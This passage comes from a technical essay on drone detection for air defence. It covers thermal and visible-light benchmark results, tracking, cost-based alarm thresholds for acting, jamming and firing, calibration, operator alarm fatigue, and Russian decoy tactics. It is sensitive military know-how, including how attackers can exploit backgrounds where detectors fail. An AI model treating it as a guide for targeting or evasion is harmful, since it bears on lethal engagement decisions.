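The detector never draws a box around the fourth drone. Average precision is the mean of the precision at the point where the detector found each drone, counting zero for any it missed, so here it is (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4, or 69%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes of object, so the two are the same for a detector that looks only for drones. The number after the @ sign is the IoU threshold, and mAP@50-95 is the average mAP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

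Average precision summarises a detector's performance across all alarm thresholds, but a working system uses only one. The detector in the example has an average precision of 69%. With a threshold of 0.7, it finds two drones and raises no false alarms, while at 0.3 it finds three and raises one. Average precision also gives every labelled drone equal weight, so a minute of easy video against clear sky can outweigh the two seconds in which a drone passes in front of trees.

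### The German Aerospace Center's thermal tests

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, gives the most detailed recent breakdown of these errors. It uses three public datasets of long-wave infrared images.

| Dataset | Pictures | Content | Pictures kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg2 | 66,438 | Drones filmed from the ground by two cameras at once | A university campus; training used a harbour |
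| LRDDv3 | 29,630 | Drones up to 200 m away, filmed from the air, in false colour | 13 separate videos |
| CST Anti-UAV | About 238,000 | Cities, mountains, forest, water and sky, by day and night and in fog | 60 of 220 videos |

In all three datasets, the test frames come from different videos than the training frames, so a detector couldn't score well by memorising a flight. *CST Anti-UAV* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that its validation frames, which developers use to check progress during training, come from the same videos as the training frames but from different clips. The figures below all use the test videos.

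Lenhard and colleagues tested seven detectors from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which search the whole image in a single pass. Four were versions of YOLOv8, from nano (n) to large (l), and three were versions of the newer YOLO11. The researchers trained all seven from scratch with the software's default settings, so a carefully tuned detector might do better.

In the first experiment, they trained the large YOLOv8 separately on each dataset and on each of the two Hamburg cameras, then tried all five resulting detectors on all five sets of test pictures. The second compared the seven detectors on CST. The third broke down the CST errors by the drone's size, its background and other conditions. These are the results of the second, with an alarm threshold of 0.25:

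| Detector | Adjustable numbers (millions) | mAP@25 | Miss rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 3.2 | 65.7% | 53.8% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8s | 11.2 | 64.8% | 41.9% | 36.7% |
| YOLOv8m | 25.9 | 71.1% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
| YOLOv8l | 43.7 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 3.0% |
| YOLO11s | 9.4 | 74.2% | 47.2% | 6.8% |
| YOLO11m | 20.1 | 73.4% | 49.6% | 6.4% |
| YOLO11l | 25.3 | 75.9% | 47.1% | 4.7% |

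Every detector missed more than 40% of the drones. Detectors with similar average scores can also make very different errors. YOLOv8n and YOLOv8s, in the first two rows, differ by less than one percentage point in mAP, but for every 1,000 drones, YOLOv8n would find 462 and add about 42 false boxes, while YOLOv8s would find 581 and add about 337.

The false discovery rates are low partly because CST averages about one drone per frame. YOLOv8l produced roughly 14 false boxes per 1,000 frames. If it did the same while watching a sky with no drones at 25 frames a second, it would produce nearly 1,300 false boxes an hour, and its false discovery rate would be 100% because every box would be false. Many of those boxes would mark the same object in successive frames, so there would be fewer separate alarms.

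Some of the misses may come from faulty labels. Lenhard and colleagues found misplaced bounding boxes and inconsistent labels on duplicated frames, but did not estimate how many errors these caused.

### Which drones the detector missed

The miss rates below are for YOLOv8l. The other six detectors had trouble in broadly the same conditions.

| Condition | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Drone smaller than 8 × 8 pixels | 70.5% |
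| 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 pixels | 45.2% |
| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels | 34.3% |
| 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels | 69.0% |
| Water background | 11.9% |
| Sky | 22.2% |
| Mountains | 51.1% |
| Jungle | 58.2% |
| Buildings | 64.3% |
| Urban areas | 67.8% |
| No thermal crossover | 37.7% |
| Thermal crossover | 65.3% |

A drone smaller than 8 by 8 pixels fits inside a single cell of the finest grid these detectors use. The quadcopter in the earlier pointing example would probably be this small, since it is 6 pixels wide when the camera starts looking for it at 1 km. The miss rate is also high for the biggest drones, probably because they make up no more than 1% of the labelled drones and the detector had few to learn from.

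Against water, YOLOv8l had an mAP of 99.9% but missed 11.9% of the drones. Both figures can be right because average precision also counts boxes that score below the alarm threshold, which was 0.25. The detector evidently marked nearly all the drones and ranked them above its false alarms, but gave about one in eight a score below the threshold. A lower threshold might recover those drones with few added errors. Against buildings, mAP was only 57.3%, so lowering the threshold would add many more errors.

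The false discovery rate was also highest against backgrounds with buildings, at 11.1%, partly because the detector mistook aircraft for drones. Adding more training images with buildings might not fix this, since 43% of the training frames already had them in the background.

Thermal crossover affected more than half of the drones in CST. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the background, because many of the affected drones were in front of a building's façade. Lenhard and colleagues overlaid the results from all seven detectors and found that the drones missed by every detector were clustered along that façade. Some of these drones had no crossover label. The structure of the wall may also have hidden them, or the labels may miss some cases of low contrast.

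### Training data and changes of camera

On CST, mAP@25 ranged from 64.8% to 75.9% across seven detectors, and from 13.1% to 74.7% when YOLOv8l was trained on different data. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training data, because the alternative training sets included images from quite different cameras, while all seven detectors belong to one family. Using a larger model improved the score little, as YOLO11s nearly matched YOLOv8l with about a fifth as many parameters.

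Training on more images didn't always give better results either. Training on LRDDv3, which has 18,460 images, gave an mAP of 42.6% on CST, while training on Hamburg2, which has 49,741, gave 29.1%.

The two Hamburg cameras, made by FLIR and InfraTec, come closest to isolating the effect of the camera because they filmed the same flights, though from different viewpoints. A detector trained on InfraTec pictures scored 61.4% on the FLIR test pictures, almost as much as the 62.5% scored by a detector trained on FLIR pictures. On the InfraTec test pictures, however, the FLIR-trained detector scored only 45.9%, compared with 69.0% for the InfraTec-trained one. A buyer who replaces one thermal camera with another therefore can't assume that the old error rates still apply, even at the same site.

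A detector trained on CST, which has a greater variety of scenes, scored 75.1% on images of a campus. The FLIR-trained detector scored lower, even though its training images came from the same camera as the test images. It had been trained on images of a harbour.

The fixed alarm threshold of 0.25 also caused missed detections. On the InfraTec pictures, the CST-trained detector had an mAP of 54.3% but missed 93.4% of the drones. It must have marked many of them with scores below the threshold, so a unit that changes its camera has to check the threshold again. On LRDDv3, the same detector missed 99.9% of the drones and had an mAP of 1%, so no threshold would have made it work. LRDDv3's false colours may be part of the reason, but its drones also appear from different angles and against different scenes.

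### On-screen text and automatic contrast

Thermal cameras often print the time, a compass heading or a crosshair on the picture. In CST, YOLOv8l marked isolated characters as drones. When text overlapped a real drone, the box the detector drew around the drone shifted towards the text. Text can hide a small drone completely. Engineers can avoid these errors by sending the detector the picture before the camera adds the text.

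Automatic gain control is harder to avoid. A thermal sensor typically records at least 4,096 levels per pixel (12 to 16 bits), but most video has only 256 shades of grey. The camera's software therefore maps the levels to shades, and the mapping can change with every frame. In one Hamburg recording, the contrast of the whole picture changed abruptly and the detector lost a drone it had been marking, although the drone remained visible in the following frames. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the change to gain control, though they judged this from the pictures rather than from a record of the camera's settings.

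### Birds, roofs and branches in visible light

The best-known public test of detecting drones among birds is the Drone-vs-Bird Detection Grand Challenge, which began in 2017. In *The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Grand Challenge at IJCNN 2025*, Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues (2025) report that 16 algorithms competed that year, and take the variation in their results as a sign of how hard the task is.

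*Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti, 2025) describes a competition entry that finished in the top three. Laroca and colleagues trained YOLO11m on 70 of the organisers' 77 videos and on three other datasets, and kept the other seven whole videos for validation. But they swapped videos between the two groups after seeing how the detector performed, so the seven weren't an independent test.

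The average mAP@50 on these videos was 73.9%, ranging from 44.9% to 98.9%. To find small drones, the software searched four overlapping parts of each image as well as the whole image. This raised the average from 55.2% to 73.9%, and the score on one video from 1.2% to 44.9%. On a video of a drone crossing a hillside, however, mAP fell from 74.1% to 49.9%, because distant rocks and plants looked like small drones when enlarged, and even the researchers sometimes mistook them for drones.

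These scores don't measure how often the detector mistook a bird for a drone, because the challenge's organisers labelled only the drones. A bird marked as a drone lowers the precision, but without bird labels nobody can calculate the share of birds that caused a false alarm.

Laroca and colleagues also tried adding a second program to check each detection. It removed many false alarms, but it rejected so many real drones that overall performance fell with every model they tried.

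A dataset from another 2025 competition, the VIP Cup, does label birds. Sarkar, Hasan and colleagues (2025) report in *EGD-YOLO* a precision of 86.4% on visible-light pictures, 90% on thermal pictures and 90.1% on the two combined, so about 10% to 14% of the detector's boxes were wrong. The pictures come from only 30 videos, and the researchers divided them into training and validation sets by type and size of object, not by video. Nearly identical frames from one flight could therefore be in both sets, which would make the detector look more accurate than it would be on a new flight. The dataset is also about 55% drones, a far higher base rate than over an airbase.

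The same doubt applies to one of the few published tests on a military drone. Zaritskyi, in *Object Detection Models in Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, took about 1,000 frames from videos of the Shahed-136 and used 78% for training and 22% for testing. The paper does not say whether frames from the same video were kept in the same set. A detector small enough for a microcontroller had an F1 score of 97% in validation and 88% on the test frames. A larger detector marked the triangular roof of a house instead of the delta-winged drone above it.

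Trees cause misses as well as false alarms. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2025), in *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection*, explain that a drone's rotor arms can look like nearby branches. They combined YOLO with a network designed to find camouflaged animals. Improvements to the training data and the network cut the miss rate by up to 39.1 percentage points from their first version.

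### Whether tracking makes up for missed frames

These miss rates are for single frames, but a real system processes many frames in a row. If YOLOv8l had a 53.7% chance of missing a drone in each frame, independent of the other frames, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames would be 0.537¹⁰, or 0.2%. At 25 frames a second, ten frames take 0.4 seconds.

Errors in successive frames aren't independent. A drone hovering in front of a warm wall looks much the same in the next frame, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. Some frames may also be copies. Export rules keep many thermal cameras below 9 pictures per second, and recorders repeat pictures to fill a video of 25 frames per second, as Lenhard and colleagues observed in CST. Ten frames of such a video contain only three or four different pictures.

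Tracking can also remove false alarms. Suppose the software requires three detections in five frames before it reports a drone. If a false box had an independent 1.4% chance of appearing at a given place in each frame, it would pass this test about 3 times in 100,000. A drone that the detector finds in 46.3% of frames would pass 43% of the time, and could still pass in the next five frames if it failed. The test doesn't remove errors that repeat in every frame, such as a rock that the detector keeps mistaking for a drone.

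In tests, the benefit of checking detections across frames depended on the kind of error. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes tracking drones with a mobile-phone base station used as a radar, where most of the false objects were noise. Discarding objects whose position or speed didn't fit a consistent path cut false objects from 61.34 to 2.58 per frame and kept 87.64% of the drone detections. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026) applied a similar idea to thermal cameras by withholding tracks until later frames confirmed them. This removed one-frame false alarms but raised HOTA, a score for both finding objects and linking them correctly across frames, only from 82.4% to 82.5%.

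Combining several frames helps most when the object's appearance changes between them. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey from wind turbines. As a bird changed posture in flight, the software combined the class probabilities from successive frames and identified the species with over 99% confidence within three to four seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 60 to 80 metres in that time, which is usually an acceptable delay for a base. The system still had trouble with paragliders, which can keep a bird-like outline the whole time they are in view.

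Tracking doesn't always prevent confusion with distant birds, either. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) reports that the leading method in the 2021 Drone-vs-Bird challenge used tracks to adjust its scores, but still couldn't distinguish distant birds from drones in most scenarios. In their visible-light study, Lenhard and colleagues found that false alarms recurred at the same places in the image across most test samples. With a fixed camera, an operator could mask those places, but the system would then miss any drone that flew through them.

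Software can also fill the gaps in a track. Laroca and colleagues looked up to six frames back and six ahead, and added boxes in a gap if the detector had found the drone on both sides of it. This recovered some missed drones but also added a few false alarms. The method can't help with a drone that the detector never finds, and waiting for six more frames delays the result by about a quarter of a second at 25 frames a second.

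Xie and colleagues tested 20 trackers on the same CST test videos that the German study used. The highest state accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 67.7% on Anti-UAV410, an older thermal dataset with larger drones and simpler backgrounds. State accuracy is an average over all frames, using the IoU when the drone is visible and giving credit for reporting its absence when it isn't. It doesn't measure the share of drones found, so a tracker that stayed on a tiny drone throughout could score only about 30% if its boxes were two pixels off.

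*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) notes that tracking tests commonly assume the drone is present in the first frame, whereas a real system must discover it and find it again after it disappears. The two best trackers in Xie and colleagues' test search the whole image, so they can recover a drone that reappears somewhere else. It would be more useful for a base to know the share of flights in which the system found the drone early enough to act, together with the number of false tracks per hour, but none of these tests reports both.

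### What public datasets can't show about military systems

A military system could do much better than the detectors above, because it may have a better lens, a cooled sensor that detects smaller temperature differences, and secret training pictures of the drones it is meant to stop. It could also do worse at a new site or after a change of camera, as the Hamburg results suggest. An outsider can't tell which without the system's own test data.

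Lenhard and colleagues reviewed nine public thermal datasets and found that four didn't state which infrared band the camera used. The drones in the LRDDv3 dataset are at most 200 m away, a tenth of the range that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for a thermal camera. Pictures of military drones are especially scarce, and Zaritskyi notes that nobody had studied how piston-engined drones such as the Shahed-136 appear in infrared.

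If a drone and the wall behind it give off the same amount of heat in the camera's band, training the detector cannot restore the contrast. This difficulty applies to secret systems too.

Researchers are starting to get more realistic data. In September 2026 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) opened a competition to combine data from radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones into one picture of the air. NCIA's *NATO launches data challenge to counter drone threats* (2026) says competitors will receive real operational data and NATO will announce the winners in February 2027. The announcement doesn't mention publishing error rates for the cameras alone, so a buyer will probably still have to get those rates from the supplier or measure them in acceptance trials.

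## Setting the alarm threshold

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also misses drones so faint or distant that they score no higher than a bird. Lowering it to catch the last few drones usually adds the most false alarms. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) measured this tradeoff in a related task, detecting damaged blades on a drone in flight. A threshold that caught 80% of the faults had a false alarm rate of 20.4%. Catching 90% raised the rate to 46%, and 95% raised it to 69.4%.

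Some thresholds apply before the camera is used, such as the radar's filter for slow objects. 廖 and 唐 (2026) note in *如何让“仿生鸟”现形*, an article for the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily*, that drones built to look like birds benefit from this filter. Lowering the vision detector's threshold won't bring back a track that the radar has already dropped.

### A quiet day and an attack

Suppose that on a quiet day an airbase tracks 2 drones and 2,000 birds, balloons and other objects. The system detects 95% of drones and has a false alarm rate of 1% per non-drone track. On average it raises 1.9 true alarms and 20 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. Detecting every drone would hardly change this, because 2 true alarms out of 22 is still about 9%.

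For 90% of the airbase's alarms to be right, there can be only one false alarm for every nine true ones. The false alarm rate would have to be

detection rate × (drones / non-drones) × (share wrong / share right)

which is 0.95 × (2 / 2,000) × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 1 in 9,500 tracks.

Suppose 200 drones attack among the same 2,000 other tracks. The same detector, at the same threshold, raises 190 true alarms and 20 false ones, so about 90% of its alarms are correct.

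The unit could get close to 1 false alarm in 10,000 tracks by raising the threshold, but it would miss more drones. The number missed depends on how much the scores of drones and non-drones overlap. The table below assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 95% and 1% above.

| False alarm rate per non-drone track | Drones detected | Quiet day: false alarms | Quiet day: alarms that are right | Attack: drones missed | Attack: alarms that are right |
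|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 200 | 1% | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 95% | 20 | 9% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 2 | 45% | 38 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 0.2 | 86% | 80 | 99.8% |

The strictest setting might appeal to a crew on a quiet day, though it misses four drones in ten. During the attack it would let 70 more drones through than the 1% setting and would avoid about 20 false alarms. Real scores won't follow such neat curves, so a unit has to measure its own system's scores.

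Lowering the threshold when an attack begins would help, but the first drone arrives while the apparent base rate is still that of a quiet day. To lower it in time, the unit needs another reason to expect drones, such as an intelligence report or a warning from a neighbouring base.

A second sensor, such as a camera checking radar tracks, can increase the share of alarms that are correct without missing many more drones. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, gives an example from air cargo. One scanner catches 90% of threats, but only 15% of its alarms are correct. When a second scanner checks the flagged items, the two catch 88% of threats, and 78% of the final alarms are correct. Both scanners wrongly flag 5% of the harmless items they check, but threats make up only 1% of the items reaching the first scanner and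 15% of those reaching the second.

### The cost rule

To choose a threshold, someone has to compare the harm from the two errors. Let p be the probability that an object is a drone, F the cost of acting on a non-drone, and M the extra loss from failing to act on a drone. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

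which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should act at any probability above 1%. If the two do equal harm, it should act above 50%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a life, but someone has to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. M, the harm from a miss, should include only the damage that the action would have prevented. If a jammer stops half of the drones it is used against, M is half the damage that one drone does.

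In terms of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, the system should act when

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (non-drones / drones)

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm requires an evidence ratio of about 20 on the quiet day but only 0.2 during the attack. The rule therefore favours an alarm during the attack even for some tracks that look more like birds than drones. In practice F would also rise, because an operator handling 190 real alarms has less time for false ones.

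Some researchers fix the false alarm rate instead of estimating how harmful each kind of error is. *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on detecting drones by sound, cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which proves that for any given false alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio detects the most drones. The paper reports detection at false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) describes setting thresholds that allow false alarms on 1% or 5% of non-drone recordings, then keeping them fixed while measuring false alarms on two unrelated sets of recordings. The same check would be useful for cameras, because a threshold set against one background may produce far more false alarms against another. But even at a 1% false alarm rate, nine in ten alarms on the quiet day are wrong, so a unit would do better to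 decide how many false alarms per hour it can handle and set the threshold accordingly.

### Separate thresholds for separate actions

F and M differ between actions, so each action needs its own threshold. The ratios below are invented examples for a base with friendly aircraft nearby.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly (F) | Cost of failing to act (M) | F : M | Act when the probability exceeds |
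|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera | A few seconds of camera time | Losing the chance to classify the drone early | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| Alert an operator | Half a minute of attention | Losing time to identify the drone and decide | 1 : 49 | 2% |
| Jam | Disrupted friendly radios and drones | The drone continues its mission | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| Fire | Ammunition, falling debris, perhaps a friendly aircraft | The drone may reach its target | 9 : 1 | 90% |

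On the quiet day, an alarm has a 9% chance of being a drone. That is high enough to justify turning a camera and alerting an operator, but not jamming. During the attack, the chance is just over 90%, which barely passes the threshold for firing. With a single threshold for all four actions, the system would either fire at birds or leave the camera idle until a drone was almost certain.

The camera's threshold can be especially low on a quiet day. If each look takes 10 seconds, one camera could inspect all 2,002 tracks in under six hours of viewing, assuming the tracks were spread through the day. During an attack, F rises because each look at a bird delays a look at a drone.

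Wrongful jamming can be harmful, as in the US exercise where a counter-drone system knocked out a squadron's own communications. Wrongful firing can be worse, but how the harm of a false alarm compares with that of a missed drone depends on the place. If soldiers in a trench with no friendly aircraft overhead shoot at a bird, they waste a few rounds and reveal their position, while a missed drone may kill them. Their threshold would therefore be much lower than the airbase's.

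For jamming and firing, p has to be the probability that a track is a hostile drone, which a vision detector doesn't supply. If a track is 97% likely to be a drone and 80% of drones in that area are hostile, p is 78%, below the 90% needed to fire.

The formula also compares acting now with never acting. While a drone is far away, the crew can wait for a better image and lose little, so M is small and the threshold for firing is high. As the drone gets closer, the crew has less time for another chance, so M rises and the threshold falls.

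### Checking what a score of 0.9 means

The cost rule needs probabilities, so the detector's scores have to be calibrated: about nine in ten objects scored 0.9 should be drones. To check this, the unit collects tracks whose true class it knows, groups them by score and counts the drones in each group. Here is an invented result:

| Score | Tracks | Drones | Actual share of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
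| About 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| About 0.7 | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| About 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 70% |

This detector is overconfident. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap between its score of 0.9 and the 70% of tracks that were drones, because with 100 tracks the share for a calibrated detector would normally fall between 84% and 96%. A check on only 10 tracks would reveal little. Each track should count only once, however many frames it has. The unit could correct the overconfidence by treating a score of 0.9 as 70%, and then check the correction on new tracks.

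A detector can be calibrated without being useful. One that gave every object on the quiet day a score of 0.001 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish a drone from a bird.

As with the Anti2 dataset, the probability that a calibrated score represents changes with the base rate, and so does the action it justifies. If a score of 0.9 is calibrated on data in which half the objects are drones, an object with that score on the quiet day has a 0.9% probability of being a drone, which is enough to turn a camera but not to alert an operator. During the attack the probability is 47%, enough for jamming if the drone is likely to be hostile.

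Retraining can also change what a score means. In the thermal tests by Lenhard and colleagues, changing only the training data raised the share of wrong boxes on the CST test videos from 3% to as much as 76% at the same threshold. A threshold therefore has to be rechecked after any software update that retrains the detector.

Sometimes the score doesn't measure how likely it is that a drone is present. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a system whose detectors reported their confidence in whatever label they had chosen, including "no drone". When the developers ran three detectors on background noise, all three correctly reported no drone, but the fusion software treated their confidence as evidence of a drone and produced a threat score of 0.68. The developers fixed the error by adding a separate value for the probability that a drone was present.

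### How people respond to frequent false alarms

The evidence closest to air defence comes from a study of pilots. In *Effect of false alarm rate on pilot use and trust of automation*, a 1998 MIT thesis, Cafarelli put US Air Force F-16 pilots in a realistic simulator with a missile warning sensor set to one of three false alarm rates. As the rate rose, the pilots reacted more slowly to warnings and more missiles hit their aircraft. The slowdown seemed to level off at higher rates. Even pilots who had little trust in the sensor preferred to keep some of its automation on.

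*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes a US Army-sponsored experiment in which 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no warning aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures.

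After a true alarm, students responded in 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the equivalent trials, so the false alarms made responses slower than having no aid. The false-alarm group also followed the target less well than the perfect-aid group, even while the alarm was silent, probably because they kept checking the gauge.

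A delay of 1.3 seconds isn't serious in itself, since a drone at 20 metres per second covers only 26 metres in that time. But 56% of that aid's alarms were right, compared with 9% on the quiet day, and real failures were far more common than real drones would be. Rare events are harder to catch. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as such emails became rarer.

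Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms do more damage than misses probably doesn't apply to a counter-drone system. Students using an aid that tended to miss failures caught 95% of those it missed, because the gauge was right in front of them, but an operator can't watch the whole sky for drones the system misses.

Other studies have found that the false alarm rate has less effect on how people respond to warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving simulator studies in which people followed collision warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates. In its own experiment, drivers ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings.

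People may also tire of correct alarms. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study civilian movement after more than 3,000 air alerts between March and September 2022. The response weakened over the months, by about as much in places with fewer false alarms as in places with more. It weakened more where people had recently spent longer under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Civilians deciding whether to shelter face a different situation from a crew on duty, but the result suggests that a unit should track the total number of alarms as well as the share that are false.

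### When a miss may kill

Designers of safety alarms often set thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. The quiet-day figures support it up to a point. If an operator needs half a minute to check an alarm, 20 false alarms take ten minutes a day, which is time worth spending if a missed drone could kill someone. A 91% share of false alarms isn't enough reason to raise the threshold.

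The objection to a low threshold is that frequent false alarms may lead operators to respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all. If nobody acts on a true alarm, the result is the same as a miss, even though the system logs a detection. In the table of thresholds, moving from a 1% to a 10% false alarm rate increases detection from 95% to 99.6%. That gain disappears if the extra 180 false alarms a day lead operators to ignore about one true alarm in 20.

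False alarms also come in bursts. If a flock of birds causes 40 alarms in ten minutes, the operator has 20 minutes of checking to do. A drone detected at the end of the burst would wait ten minutes to be checked, but the drone in the airbase example reaches the base about eight minutes after its first radar echo. Checking the tracks most likely to be drones first would help, if the scores are good enough to rank them.

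A low threshold for turning the camera and a higher one for alerting the operator avoid much of this conflict, because extra cues take up camera time rather than anyone's attention. The unit still has to find out whether the operator's threshold is too low. If it logged the share of alerts on which operators made no decision in each shift, it could notice when they had stopped keeping up with the alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer-security monitoring, defines this measure for security analysts. It reports that at one large site only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks.

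## Decoys, concealment and other deliberate interference

Error rates measured on ordinary traffic stop predicting performance once an opponent adapts to the system. A detector's average miss rate depends on where the drones fly:

average miss rate = sum of (share of drones in each condition × miss rate in that condition)

Suppose a detector misses 5% of drones against the sky and 60% of drones in front of buildings. If 90% of the test drones flew against the sky and the rest in front of buildings, the average miss rate is 10.5%. Weather and birds may slightly change the share of drones seen against each background, but an opponent chooses it. If every attacking drone arrives in front of buildings, the miss rate is 60%, although the detector hasn't changed. The opponent can also send something that the tests didn't include.

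The mix of Russian drones over Ukraine has shifted toward jet-powered models. In August 2026 Ukraine's Air Force said that up to two-thirds of the attack drones in some strikes were jet-powered, though propeller models were still more common overall (Rozouvan, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in early December, for the third night running, the defenders stopped a smaller share of jet drones than of other drones. A drone that flies twice as fast spends half as long within camera range, so a crew that passed its trials against propeller drones may run out of time against jets.

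### Decoys and saturation

Russia sends cheap decoys, mainly the Gerbera and the Parodiya, alongside its attack drones. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and of a Shahed-136 at $50,000 to $70,000, so one Shahed costs as much as 17 to 35 Gerberas.

Most estimates put decoys at between a third and a half of the drones Russia launches at Ukraine. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force, put the share at 50% in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and at 40% by October (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). In a study for the Institute for Science and International Security, Anokhin counted 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 3,065 were attack drones and the remaining 40% were decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated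 Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives about 37% for February 2026, counting everything that was not a Shahed type as a decoy. Militarnyi's *OSINT* cites an analyst's estimate of 30% to 40% for about May 2026, and Frontliner gives 35% to 40% for large attacks that year.

The share of decoys also varies from night to night. On 5–6 December 2025 Russia launched 653 drones, and only 300 were attack drones, so 54% were decoys. Anokhin found that up to 80% of the drones in small, targeted attacks can be attack drones.

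Individual drones don't seem more likely to get through when they are part of a large wave. The 653 drones scored 60 hits, or 9%, while attacks with 100 to 200 drones a day sometimes reached 40% to 50%. Distance probably explains part of the difference, because drones sent at targets near the front or the border spend less time over defended territory. Anokhin argues that large waves are mainly meant to exhaust the air defences so that the far more expensive missiles in the same attack get through. For a crew, a sudden rise in the number of tracks may therefore be a sign that missiles are coming.

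### Whether a camera can tell a decoy from an attack drone in time

A decoy drone is still a drone, so a vision detector that marks it as one is correct, and decoys don't appear in the detector's false alarm rate. But the crew needs to know which drones carry a large warhead. Frontliner states that Ukrainian air defence can't distinguish those drones from decoys. If so, the official figures for the share of drones that are decoys must come partly from other evidence, such as wreckage.

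A camera would have little time to help tell an attack drone from a decoy. Suppose an attack drone has a wingspan of 2.5 m and flies at 50 metres per second. Chu and colleagues chose a width of 40 pixels for distinguishing drone models. In the 640-pixel, 2-degree view used earlier, the drone would be that wide at a range of about 1.1 km, which it would cover in 23 seconds. A sharper thermal camera that could show it at the same width from 2.1 km, CBO's limit for thermal cameras, would allow 42 seconds. Many of the attacks come at night, when a visible-light camera can detect little. The Shahed and the Gerbera both have delta wings, and there appears to be no published test of how well any detector tells them apart.

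Even imperfect classification can help when ammunition is short. Suppose a crew faces 60 attack drones and 40 decoys with 70 interceptors that never miss. If the crew fires at random, 18 attack drones get through on average. If a camera labels 95% of the attack drones and 90% of the decoys correctly, and the crew fires first at everything labelled as an attack drone and then at the rest, about two get through. If the camera labels only 60% of each type correctly, 15 get through.

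With 100 interceptors, the crew could stop all 60 attack drones by firing at everything. If it did not fire at the drones labelled as decoys, three attack drones would get through. The label is therefore more useful for deciding which drones to fire at first than which to ignore.

Ignoring a decoy is also risky. Ihnat warned that Gerberas can carry explosives, and Ukrinform's summary of an Associated Press investigation describes decoys whose live cameras help locate Ukrainian air defences.

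A clearer camera image can also mislead a crew. According to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, some Shahed drones carry mock-ups of an air-to-air missile. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in drones and radio, expects many units to go after such an "important" target. If the camera is sharp enough to show the mock-up, the crew may waste interceptors on the drone.

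Cheap interceptors reduce the need to tell decoys from armed drones, because the defender can afford to shoot at both. By the end of winter 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the drones Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Shooting at both requires more trained crews, and the system has to track and assign many more engagements at once.

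### Reduced contrast

An opponent can reduce a drone's contrast with its background or attack when the contrast is already low. In the German thermal tests, which used drones that nobody had tried to hide, the miss rate was 65% under thermal crossover and 38% without it.

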